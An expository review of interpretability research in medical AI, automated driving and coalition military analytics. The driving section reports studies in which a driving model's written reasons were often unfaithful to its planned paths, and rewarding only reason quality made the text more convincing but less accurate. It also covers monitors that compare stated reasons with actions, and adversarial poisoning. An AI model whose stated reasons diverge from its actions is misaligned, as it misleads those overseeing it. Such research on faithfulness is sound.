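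Heat maps reduced overreliance on AI in a small trial at a single hospital. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with AI, and with AI and heat maps (*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, 2026). When the researchers deliberately made the AI wrong, the radiologists deferred to it 36.1% of the time, an error known as automation bias. With heat maps, this fell to about 17%. The result is promising, but with six readers, one or two unusual people could change it considerably.

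The newest large study, by contrast, suggests that doctors do better without explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the study, which Xuhai Xu led and *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. It tested 153 primary care doctors and 623 lay people on skin diagnosis. A language model's explanations made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if they simply became more willing to follow it. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, doctors resisted wrong advice better than lay people and did best when they saw only the prediction. People often found vague or generic explanations more convincing than specific ones.

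### Why the results differ

Expertise accounts for part of the disagreement. To reject an explanation, a person has to know enough to see what is wrong with it. This fits Xu and colleagues' results, and in the mammography trial the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled. But the effect of expertise varies. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, when the AI's advice was correct, highlighted regions helped non-radiologists only if the AI's stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. Non-radiologists may have been swayed by the high stated confidence, while radiologists may have needed a reason to take low-confidence advice seriously.

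The type of explanation matters because people check different types in different ways. A doctor can compare a box with the X-ray in seconds, but has to work out which similarity matters when judging a comparison image. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses may look complete, so doctors stop considering others. These differences don't depend on whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

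The effect can also depend on whether people see the AI's output before or after forming their own view. HospiMedica reports that explanations increased reliance when people saw them before, and that an interface could require a diagnosis from the user first. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. These findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. Looking at the case first is not enough to protect doctors against wrong advice, since those in Prinster's study opened each X-ray before they saw the advice.

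The share of wrong advice determines how much each effect counts. If an explanation changes accuracy by g when the advice is right and by h when it is wrong, the overall change is

ΔA = (1 − w)g + wh

Showing highlighted regions instead of comparison images raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right (g = 7.5) and lowered it by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong (h = −2.5). Average accuracy is therefore higher with highlighted regions unless more than 75% of the advice is wrong. For the heat maps in the mammography trial, h is about 19 points if each error the radiologists no longer followed became a correct reading. If 5% of the advice is wrong and g is zero, overall accuracy then rises by only about one point. A large reduction in overreliance could therefore go unnoticed in a trial that reports only average accuracy.

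Experiments usually include more wrong advice than a good system would give, because otherwise there would be too few errors to study. Participants who see an error every few cases may become more careful than a radiologist whose system has been right all week, so the rates of overreliance in these experiments may differ from those in hospitals.

### A direct comparison

Nine of the research projects described here tested explanations with clinicians. Three of them used inherently interpretable networks and had 30 clinicians in total, plus the blackjack players. The other six, with 976 clinicians, tested explanations that were simulated or added to a model. The evidence that explanations can mislead doctors therefore comes mainly from the kind of explanation that Rudin rejects. That evidence doesn't refute her view, but the three small studies give it little support. Only the Oxford study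 compared an interpretable network's predictions with and without its explanations in a medical task, and it found no significant benefit from the explanations.

In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign doctors to an interpretable network or an equally accurate ordinary one. Some doctors in each group would see only the predictions. The others would also see an explanation, either the interpretable network's steps or a post hoc explanation of the ordinary network. The researchers would report the doctors' accuracy separately for cases where the network was right and cases where it was wrong, using only errors the networks had actually made.

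Such a trial would have to be large. If an explanation reduced how often doctors follow wrong advice from 30% to 25%, the trial would need about 1,250 readings with wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Prinster and colleagues had 191 such readings in one group and 238 in the other. If one prediction in ten were wrong, each group would need about 12,500 readings in total, and more if some doctors are much easier to mislead than others.

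## Learned features and interpretability in automated driving

A doctor who doubts a network's explanation can overrule the diagnosis, but nobody in an automated car has time to do the same with a driving decision. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's driving model of that name takes 99 milliseconds to plan a path from camera images. In that time the model also writes a reason of about 40 tokens, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres. A passenger would need seven or eight seconds to read the reason, during which the car would travel another 100 metres. Explanations of driving decisions are therefore mainly useful to engineers, crash investigators and regulators, who can spend weeks on a single decision and run experiments on the network to check whether an explanation is faithful.

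### How much of the decision people can read

The traditional design divides driving into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control, as Wörmann and colleagues describe. Networks usually learn to detect objects, while people write many of the rules for planning. In the strictest version, the planner receives only a list of objects with their positions, speeds and predicted paths. This list is a bottleneck like the one in a concept bottleneck model. The planner can't avoid a cyclist who is missing from the list. Even when a cyclist is listed, the planner can't use the fact that she looked over her shoulder before turning, unless someone has added an entry for it. The benefit of this design is that engineers can read all the information the planner received.

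In 2016 Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a network, later named PilotNet, to turn the image from a front camera directly into a steering command. It had about 250,000 parameters and learned from recordings of human drivers. Careful drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings contained few examples of recovering from a drift. The researchers therefore added images from cameras mounted to the left and right, labelled with the steering that would bring the car back. In a road test the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

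PilotNet learned to respond to the edges of the road, although nobody had labelled them. In 2017 its developers tested whether its heat maps highlighted the parts of an image that determined the steering. When they shifted only the highlighted parts sideways, the steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting the rest had much less effect. The highlighted parts therefore included most of what mattered for steering. But PilotNet didn't control the speed or choose a route, and a heat map of a busy junction would be much harder to interpret than one of a lane marking.

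UniAD, which Yihan Hu and colleagues presented in 2023, brought the readable stages back into a jointly trained network. It turns the camera images into a grid of features representing the scene from above. Separate parts of the network then track objects, map the lanes, predict where each road user will go and estimate which areas will be occupied. The planner comes last, and training adjusts the earlier parts to improve its plans.

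These outputs form only a partial bottleneck because information bypasses them in two ways. The planner also reads the grid directly, which is a side channel, and the parts pass each other long lists of numbers instead of the boxes and paths shown on screen. A box needs only a few numbers for position, size, heading and speed, so a longer list can also carry other information, such as a pedestrian's posture. If an engineer deleted a pedestrian from the tracked objects, the car might still avoid her because she remained in the grid. That would be safer than a strict bottleneck, but the list of tracked objects would no longer explain the car's path. UniAD does rely on a readable output in one step, when it moves the finished path away from areas it predicts will be occupied.

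Companies that operate automated cars publish less detail. In December 2025 Waymo described a jointly trained system whose parts exchange learned representations and also produce structured outputs, such as objects and road layout. A separate layer checks the planned path. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October 2025 that a single network turns camera images into driving commands and can also output objects, a 3D map of occupied space or text. The British company Wayve also uses an end-to-end network, and in 2024 it presented LINGO-2, a version that comments on its own driving. These descriptions don't include measurements of how much the readable outputs affect the car's path.

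### Learning to brake because the brake light is on

A network that copies drivers can learn a shortcut that tests on recorded data will not reveal. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. In their example, the camera image shows a dashboard light that turns on when the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but in the recordings it also predicts that the driver will keep braking.

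Suppose a driver brakes for two seconds in every minute and the network receives ten images a second. The brake light in the images comes on one image after the driver starts braking and goes off one image after the driver stops braking. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on will be wrong on 2 of the 600 images in each minute, an accuracy of 99.7%. But when this network drives, it will never brake, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

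De Haan and colleagues showed the effect in simulated control tasks and video games. They added the player's previous action to the picture on the screen and trained networks to copy an expert. These networks predicted the expert's actions in recorded games at least as well as networks trained without the previous action, but they played much worse.

To correct this, the researchers first trained one network on the task with many different random sets of inputs hidden, and included a signal showing which inputs were visible. They then looked for the version of the network that relied on the right causes, either by running versions on the task and comparing their scores or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the versions disagreed. Both methods need information that the recordings don't contain. In the braking example, test drives would soon show that the version without the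 light as an input drove better.

The same problem occurs even without a dashboard light. Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained to copy drivers in a simulator sometimes stopped and never started again. In the recordings, a car that was standing still usually stayed still for the next moment, so low speed predicted no acceleration. Waymo researchers had already tried to address this problem in 2018 by hiding the car's past motion in half of the training examples. A heat map might reveal that a network relies on a dashboard light, but the car's own speed has no location in the image for a heat map to highlight.

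### Driving models that write down their reasons

The newest designs, called vision-language-action models, combine a language model that processes camera images with a part that produces driving commands. They generate a written reason before they plan a path. NVIDIA advertises its Alpamayo models as a way to build interpretability into driving.

To train Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA collected 700,000 video segments labelled with a driving decision and its causes, such as "nudge right because construction barriers block the left side". People wrote some of the labels and language models wrote the rest. A label based on the whole video could cite something that happened after the driver had decided, so the labellers had to choose the causes from the two seconds before the decision. They used the later video only to identify what the driver did.

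The finished model reads the images and the car's recent motion, writes its reason, and passes everything to a decoder. The decoder starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a path of 64 points. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the decoder can attend to the images, the motion data and the prompt as well as to the written reason. Information can therefore reach the decoder without passing through the written reason, which the decoder could in principle ignore.

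Training on reasons improved the planned paths. On difficult scenes with route information, the best of six proposed paths averaged 0.87 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained without reasons. In 75 simulated scenes, the car left the road in 11% of scenes, down from 17%. NVIDIA also reports 25% fewer close encounters with other road users, but this is a fall from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scene out of 75.

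NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its outputs. Another AI model graded the reasons from 0 to 5, and a set of rules checked whether the path matched the manoeuvre in the text. The table shows how training with different scores affected a small version of the model.

| Training | Grade for reasons | Text matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
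| Copying examples only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Reward for good reasons and matching | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| The same, with a reward for safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasons made the text more convincing but less accurate about the path. The reward for matching the text to the path corrected this, although the 85% figure apparently comes from the same kind of rule-based check that supplied the reward. Agreement between text and path did little for safety by itself, and most of the drop in close encounters came with the safety reward.

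### Whether the path depends on the text

A match between text and path doesn't show that the text influenced the path, because both could follow separately from the images. To find out, researchers have to change the text and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. Any change of wording can move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

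effect = D(edited text) − D(paraphrase)

D is the average distance between the new path and the path the model planned from its own text. If a reversed decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the difference of 0.6 metres is the effect of the changed meaning. For comparison, the researchers also blanked out the cameras. The table shows results for three of the models on the same set of real driving scenes. The last column covers only scenes in which the model's own text included a planned move to the left or right.

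| Model | Text deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's paths usually matched its text, but deleting the text affected them more than changing its meaning did. The paths and text probably match mostly because both depend on the same inputs, such as the driving instruction. Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning after learning to copy examples, responded most to a changed decision, but deleting its text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. A false reason can push the path off course, but the decoder seems able to plan nearly the same path without a reason. If so, the labelled reasons may have helped mainly by shaping the model's features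 during training.

The paths from both Alpamayo models ended on the side stated in the text about half the time, as expected by chance. This may overstate the mismatch, because many of the texts describe small moves, such as a nudge around a parked truck. On a road that curves left, a car that nudges right can still end up to the left of where it was heading. Even so, someone who read only the text could not have predicted which side the path would end on.

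Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove the object the text had given as the reason. The new texts never mentioned the removed object, which suggests that the text depends on what the cameras show. But the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, the text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" and the path stayed about the same.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5 in *VLADriveBench*. They replaced the models' reasons while the models drove in a simulator. When the text falsely reported a stopped car on an empty road, Alpamayo-1.5 slowed down, and after 5.9 seconds it had covered 20 metres less than without the false text. The effects on Alpamayo-R1's planned paths were three to five times weaker. Nguyen and colleagues regard these effect sizes as upper limits, because the simulator's images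 were unlike the real ones in Alpamayo's training and probably made the model rely more on the text. Their results are compatible with those of Manalu and colleagues, whose comparison of left and right tested steering rather than speed.

A third model, ORION, shows why agreement between a model's text and its driving is weak evidence that the text's meaning guides the driving. In most situations, ORION's text matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did. But when Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the words of a text that had made ORION plan a shorter path, the resulting nonsense had almost the same effect (0.43 metres compared with 0.44). Repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect.

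A model that does act on its text also acts on mistakes in it. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and made Alpamayo-1.5's text describe a clear road. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when the model wrote its own text. It crashed in three of four trials when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, and in none when a stopped car was in the lane. Unless developers can catch such errors before the car acts on them, they have to choose between text that explains the driving and driving that errors in the text can't affect.

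*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) tries to improve the training data. A rule-based planner chooses the path, and the label explaining that choice comes from the planner's record of constraints and safety checks, so it gives the planner's actual reason. But a network trained on these paths and labels could still learn to produce the text and the path separately, so researchers would have to repeat the same tests on it.

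It is also unclear which cars will carry these models. NVIDIA describes its largest, the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, as a possible teacher for other models and a tool for evaluating and labelling data. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that a model in a car has to work within the onboard computer's limits. In Alpamayo-R1, writing the reason takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds. If developers train a smaller model to copy only the large model's paths, the large model's reasons won't explain what the smaller one does.

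### What a crash leaves behind

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Une voiture autonome capable de raisonner* suggests that written reasons for a car's manoeuvre could help justify it in court after an accident. The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe shows what investigators need from such a record. The NTSB could separate several faults because it had a log of how, at each moment, the system classified the woman the car hit and predicted her path.

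About 2.6 seconds before impact, the system classified her as a bicycle. It had discarded her earlier movement, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. A moment later it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds it reclassified her as "other", predicted that she would stay still, now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, with no room left to steer around her. The investigators also found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber changed these parts of the software, replayed the crash in simulation, and reported that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

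The log did not contain the reason the classification kept changing, since that happened inside the perception system. But the engineers could make most of the repairs without knowing the reason. They could keep an object's history when its class changed and remove the one-second delay in braking.

With an end-to-end network like PilotNet, investigators would have the sensor recordings, the parameters and the commands, but no classification and no predicted path. They could rerun the network if the company had kept the exact software version and, for a decoder like Alpamayo's, the random numbers it started from. They could also edit the recording, for example by removing the bicycle or moving the woman to a crosswalk, and see which change made the network output a braking command. This is better evidence of a cause than a written reason, but each edit has to be realistic in every sensor's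 data. The company would also have no rule to correct, so it would have to retrain the network and check that the new version had not become worse in other situations.

A system like UniAD would fall between the two. Investigators could see from its log whether it had tracked the woman and where it had predicted she would go. If it had tracked her correctly and still hit her, they would know that the planning was at fault, but they would need experiments to learn more.

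### Does testing find more faults?

Defenders of testing can reply that engineers find most faults by driving, on the road and in simulation, and seldom by reading a network's internals. Causal confusion supports their view, because De Haan and colleagues' networks looked good on recordings and failed only when they had to act. *Alpamayo-R1* makes the same point, that a model can predict recorded paths well without driving reliably. Simulation also supplies dangerous situations that developers can't collect on the road. Wörmann and colleagues note that no ordinary dataset shows the car about to hit someone. NVIDIA (2026) has announced software that trains driving models on the simulated consequences of their own decisions, which should also help against causal confusion.

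A simulated test covers only what the simulator can represent. In NVIDIA's tests of Alpamayo-R1, other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car, and the researchers left out events in which the car had moved more than four metres from its original route. The number of scenes also limits what a test can show. By the rule of three, a model that passed 75 independent scenes without a failure could still fail in 4% of similar ones.

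Developers don't publish how many faults driving tests and readable outputs each find, so nobody can compare the two approaches numerically. It seems likely that driving tests find more, and that readable outputs mainly shorten the search for the cause, as they did in Tempe. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* that the safety case for a complex system will often need a variety of methods, since most methods address only one weakness. Waymo, which has the strongest published record on the road, still gives its system structured outputs.

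Unlike people, software can also read these outputs while the car is moving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that compare a model's stated reason with its planned path. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed limits on what a car may do still come mainly from rule-based checks outside the model. Such a check can reject a path that crosses a pedestrian's predicted path without using any written reason, but it still depends on the prediction. In Tempe, a check based on the system's predictions would have found nothing in the car's way until about 1.5 seconds before the impact.

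## Learned features and interpretability in coalition operations

Analysts in a coalition headquarters usually have more time to judge a network's output than anyone in a moving car, but they may have to rely on a network that another country built and that uses data from another country's sensors. Their task is coalition situational understanding. In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, Preece and Cerutti (2019) divide it into insight, an accurate picture of what is happening, and foresight, a judgement of what may follow. The evidence comes from cameras, microphones, other sensors and written reports, and each partner owns some of them.

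In one of their imagined examples, a network watching the cameras in a public marketplace detects a burst of violent movement. The system then fetches sound from nearby microphones, which have recorded rhythmic chanting, and someone who knows the region recognises a harmless ritual dance. The movement was unusual, but ruling out a threat required both the sound and local knowledge.

Preece and Cerutti worked in the Distributed Analytics and Information Science International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), a US-UK research programme that began in 2016 and also produced the 2017 survey of interpretability. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the programme.

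### Why the setting is hard for learned features

Neural networks need many training examples, but the events that matter most are rare. In *Coalition situational understanding via explainable neuro-symbolic reasoning and learning*, Preece, Braines and colleagues (2021) write that representative training examples are usually sparse.

Conditions also change after a network is trained. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, expect partners to start an operation with models trained on data from earlier operations, and to have little time to clean and label new data. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that US Army analysts identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven, the US military's image analysis system, was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. A coalition that forms in days may have no data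 from the place where it is going, so it may be unable to test a network beforehand as a hospital can on its own patients' records.

Adversaries will try to deceive the network, for example by repainting vehicles or feeding false data to the sensors. Explanations can make this easier. DAIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Contested Multi-Domain Coalition Operations* lists research on attackers who use a model's explanations to develop their attacks. For example, an adversary could use a heat map meant for analysts to find which part of a vehicle affected the network's output, and then disguise that part.

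Coalition partners often can't share recordings because of secrecy or a slow connection. Instead, they can each train a copy of the same model on their own data and share only the parameters, which the coalition averages. With this method, called federated learning, nobody can inspect all the training data, and one bad contribution can spoil the result. If three partners send the values 0.9, 1.1 and −5 for the same weight, the average is −1. Taking the middle value, 0.9, would limit the damage here, but a subtler attack might use values within the normal range.

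In *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams*, Braines, Cerutti and colleagues (2020) describe an analyst applying a ready-made network to a partner's camera. The network had learned to recognise activities from a general collection of videos. On the feed from a nightclub, it frequently reported shot put and hammer throw. The user can mark these as regular results for that camera so that later stages ignore them. This removes false alarms quickly, without retraining. But if someone in the club really threw something, the network might report a shot put, and the system would ignore that too.

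### Networks for simple events, rules for complex ones

DAIS researchers combine neural networks with explicit rules, an approach called neuro-symbolic. The networks recognise simple events, such as a siren, in short stretches of video or sound. The rules then combine simple events from one or more sensors into complex events, such as an attack. The simple events play much the same role as the concepts in a concept bottleneck model, but the rules also cover order and time. In the software that Braines and colleagues describe, a user can define a bombing by linking icons for "explosion" and "siren", and the program generates the rule.

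Suppose the rule reports a bombing when a siren follows an explosion within five minutes, and the network gives every minute of sound a probability for each type of event. If s is the probability of a siren in the current minute and e₁ to e₅ are the probabilities of an explosion in the five minutes before it, the probability of a bombing is

P = s × [1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)(1 − e₄)(1 − e₅)]

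If the siren has a probability of 0.9, two of the earlier minutes have explosion probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, and the others have 0, then P is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.68.

An analyst can read the rule, the time window and the probability of each simple event. If she learns that engineers set off a controlled explosion in the minute with a probability of 0.7, she can set that value to 0, and P falls to 0.18. She can also change the window without retraining anything.

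She can't tell why the network gave that minute 0.7. *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a pretrained network turns each second of sound into 128 numbers, and a second network turns these into probabilities for ten types of sound. The 128 numbers have no labels to show what each one represents. A slammed steel door or a fault in a partner's microphone might produce the same 0.7 as a bomb. The formula also treats the minutes as independent, so it would count one microphone fault as two pieces of evidence if that fault caused both the 0.7 and the 0.2.

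Nobody has to label the individual sounds, because the rule consists of additions and multiplications, which backpropagation can pass through. A small increase in the 0.7 raises P by 0.72 times as much, and a small increase in the 0.2 raises it by 0.27 times as much. If the event is labelled as a bombing, training therefore puts the most upward pressure on the score of the minute that already sounded most like an explosion. However, only the rule's result is compared with the label. If a car alarm followed every explosion in the training data, the network could learn to classify the alarm as an explosion and still produce a result that matches the label.

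### How well the combination works

In *A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing* (2020), Roig Vilamala, Taylor and colleagues compared this design with a network that also had to learn the rule. They joined short recordings of city sounds, such as gunshots and drilling, in random order. A complex event began or ended when the same type of sound occurred twice within a window of two to five seconds. The table shows how often each system recognised the pattern, and the 2021 system's results on a similar task with balanced data.

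| Window | Network only (2020) | Network and rules (2020) | Network and rules (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 18% | 52% | 87% |
| 3 seconds | 20% | 42% | 76% |
| 4 seconds | 23% | 46% | 71% |
| 5 seconds | 19% | 45% | 64% |

The rules clearly helped when training data were scarce, but the 2020 comparison was with a simple network that had no memory for sequences. The system with rules also identified 60% to 64% of the single sounds correctly, while the simple network performed at chance. That difference means less than it seems, because nothing in the simple network's training specified which of its internal outputs should stand for "siren".

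Accuracy fell with longer windows because the network had more sounds to get right. A network that recognises each sound 93% of the time would get every sound right in about 86% of two-second windows and 70% of five-second windows, which roughly matches the decline in the last column. A real attack may unfold over hours. When Roig Vilamala and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, accuracy hardly changed, but at 40% or more, training sometimes failed.

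People had to write the rules for these systems. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, instead started from trained networks and learned readable rules from their outputs. Their method chooses the rules with the lowest score:

score = length of the rules + penalties for examples they don't explain

The penalty for an example is higher if the network was more confident about it. Suppose a rule of length 5 doesn't explain two examples, with penalties of 10 and 2. Its score is 5 + 10 + 2 = 17. A rule of length 9 that doesn't explain only the second example scores 9 + 2 = 11, so the method chooses the longer rule. One task was to learn the rule of a card game in which the highest card in the first player's suit wins. The method beat random forests and neural networks trained on the same amount of data, even when up to about 80% of the test images were of an unfamiliar kind, such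 as cards from a different deck. This is encouraging for operations in changing conditions, though the rules of a card game are much simpler than an enemy's plans.

Preece, Braines and colleagues (2021) report in *Coalition Situational Understanding Via Adaptive, Trusted and Resilient Distributed Artificial Intelligence Analytics* that their neuro-symbolic system performed robustly when attackers had poisoned its models. Their case study was a coordinated attack in a city, based on a NATO exercise.

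Some of the same researchers later got better results from a network whose learned rules nobody can read. In *Toward Foundation Models for Online Complex Event Detection in CPS-IoT*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2025) built artificial five-minute sequences of everyday activities from real recordings of motion and sound, and defined ten complex events, such as starting work without washing one's hands after using the toilet. Mamba, a type of network that keeps a compressed memory of what came before, was more accurate than the neuro-symbolic systems, even though people had supplied those systems' rules. It also coped better with sequences longer than those in its training data.

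Language models were better at recognising the events than at timing them. With a perfect list of activities and three worked examples, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.89 out of 1 for naming the events that had occurred within five minutes. When it also had to give their times, it returned the right number of labels only 44% of the time, and those answers scored 0.50. Language models have improved a lot since then, so these scores may be out of date.

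Mamba needed 10,000 labelled sequences, more than 800 hours of recordings, which no coalition could collect for bombings. The group's next paper, *Scaling Online Complex Event Detection with Synthetic Supervision* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2025), cut the number of labelled sequences by a factor of five. The researchers first trained the network on artificial lists of events, which are easy to generate, then connected it to the sensors. The network remained competitive with the strongest alternatives.

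However, analysts can no longer read or edit the rule that the system applies. Roig Vilamala and colleagues had already raised this objection to Neuroplex, an earlier system in which a network imitates the user's rules. Users can't know whether the network will follow the rules in situations absent from its training data, and even a small change to a rule requires retraining the network. These drawbacks could matter more than a few points of accuracy in an operation where the definition of a threat changes from day to day.

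### Reasons and uncertainty

An analyst using a partner's network for the first time has no experience of its errors. Tomsett and colleagues argue that analysts in a coalition must therefore calibrate their trust, matching it to how trustworthy the system is, quickly and separately for each output. They want the system to explain its outputs and report its uncertainty.

In their example, a network identifies types of enemy vehicle, and an explanation of one output shows that the network relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst doubts the answer because she knows that the enemy doesn't match patterns to vehicle types. Another vehicle has a pattern that never appeared in the training data. An explanation might be meaningless in this case because the network has learned no suitable features for the image, but the analyst could tell from high uncertainty that the output may be unreliable.

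An ordinary probability doesn't give this warning, because 50% can mean either that the evidence is balanced or that there isn't any. Evidential learning, one of the methods Tomsett and colleagues recommend, separates the two. The network estimates an amount of evidence eₖ for each of K classes, and then

S = K + Σ eₖ

pₖ = (eₖ + 1)/S

u = K/S

Here pₖ is the probability of class k, and u is the uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. The table shows three images of a vehicle that could be a tank or a truck.

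| Image | Evidence for tank | Evidence for truck | Probability of tank | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of a familiar tank | 18 | 0 | 95% | 0.1 |
| Familiar kind of vehicle, half hidden | 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Unknown camouflage | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |

For the half-hidden vehicle, the analyst needs a better picture. For the unknown camouflage, she should ignore the network and look for herself.

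The network has to learn when to output low evidence. In the version Tomsett and colleagues describe, it learns this from artificial images unlike the training data, so it may still make confident predictions about real, unfamiliar inputs that don't resemble those images. A good decoy is a harder problem because the enemy builds it to look familiar, so the network would output high evidence for it.

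Tomsett and colleagues did not test their proposal on users, and they cite a survey that found no systematic studies of how this kind of uncertainty affects decisions. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* cites an automated driving experiment in which people who could see the car's uncertainty spent more time on other tasks but took control faster. It also cites a study in which telling people the probability of a malfunction in advance kept them from temporarily losing trust after one occurred, though their trust was better calibrated only if the car deserved it.

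### When explanations helped a human teammate

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested explanations of a software robot's decisions with people who had never worked with it. The robot gathered materials for a house in the video game Minecraft, following small decision trees that the researchers had written. Each participant completed three rounds, one with a short phrase describing the robot's current decision, one with the whole tree and one with no explanation.

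In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. Both explanations helped them understand what the robot was doing, and the tree also helped them predict what it would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot as fast as they could. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the tree did not help them. The 17 faster players took longer when they had explanations. Paleja and colleagues suspect that these players already understood the robot well enough, so reading the explanations only slowed them down. Participants as a whole still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations.

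The trees showed the exact rules the robot followed, so the explanations were completely faithful, but they still slowed the better players down. This supports giving an analyst under time pressure a short reason first and details only on request. But the players were 18 to 23 years old, and the researchers divided them into two groups only after seeing how fast they built. Because the robot was designed to be helpful, the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help people notice that a machine is wrong or that an enemy has deceived it, which is the main reason for wanting explanations in a coalition. As in the medical studies, how much people liked an explanation was a poor guide to whether it helped them.

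### What military policy asks for

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them in its revised AI strategy of 2024. One of them, "explainability and traceability", is that applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Another requires testing and assurance throughout a system's life.

The UK's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that developers design systems to make this possible. It also states that complete transparency about how every system works is neither desirable nor practicable. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on how its teams should put the policy's principles into practice.

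The US Department of Defense adopted its AI principles in 2020. They require testing and "traceable" AI, meaning that staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 puts much more weight on speed. It calls for the newest commercial models to be available to the forces within 30 days of public release, treats slow testing and certification as obstacles, and lets a board waive requirements not set by law.

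All three sets of principles require testing and some form of traceability. They are weaker on explanation, because the word "appropriate" leaves open how much a user must understand, and none of them requires an inherently interpretable network. Coalitions also make traceability harder. The US principle calls for data sources that staff can audit, but an analyst who uses a partner's model may have no right to see its training data.

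There is little public evidence from real operations. The DAIS papers report experiments on artificial sequences and demonstrations. Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues came closest to an operation in *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (2020). Their software shows events from US and UK sensors on a map, with explanations, and they ran it on recordings from live exercises. They had planned experiments with users but not yet run them. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven to combine intelligence data and support commanders' decisions, but there seem to be no public figures on how often it is wrong in use or how often analysts notice its errors.

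Investigations may therefore remain the main source of public evidence, as they were for the Tornado. If a neuro-symbolic system raised a false alarm, a board of inquiry could read the rule and see which simple event had triggered the alarm. The board would have to run experiments on the network to find out why it had detected that event, and the partner that built the network would have to agree to them.
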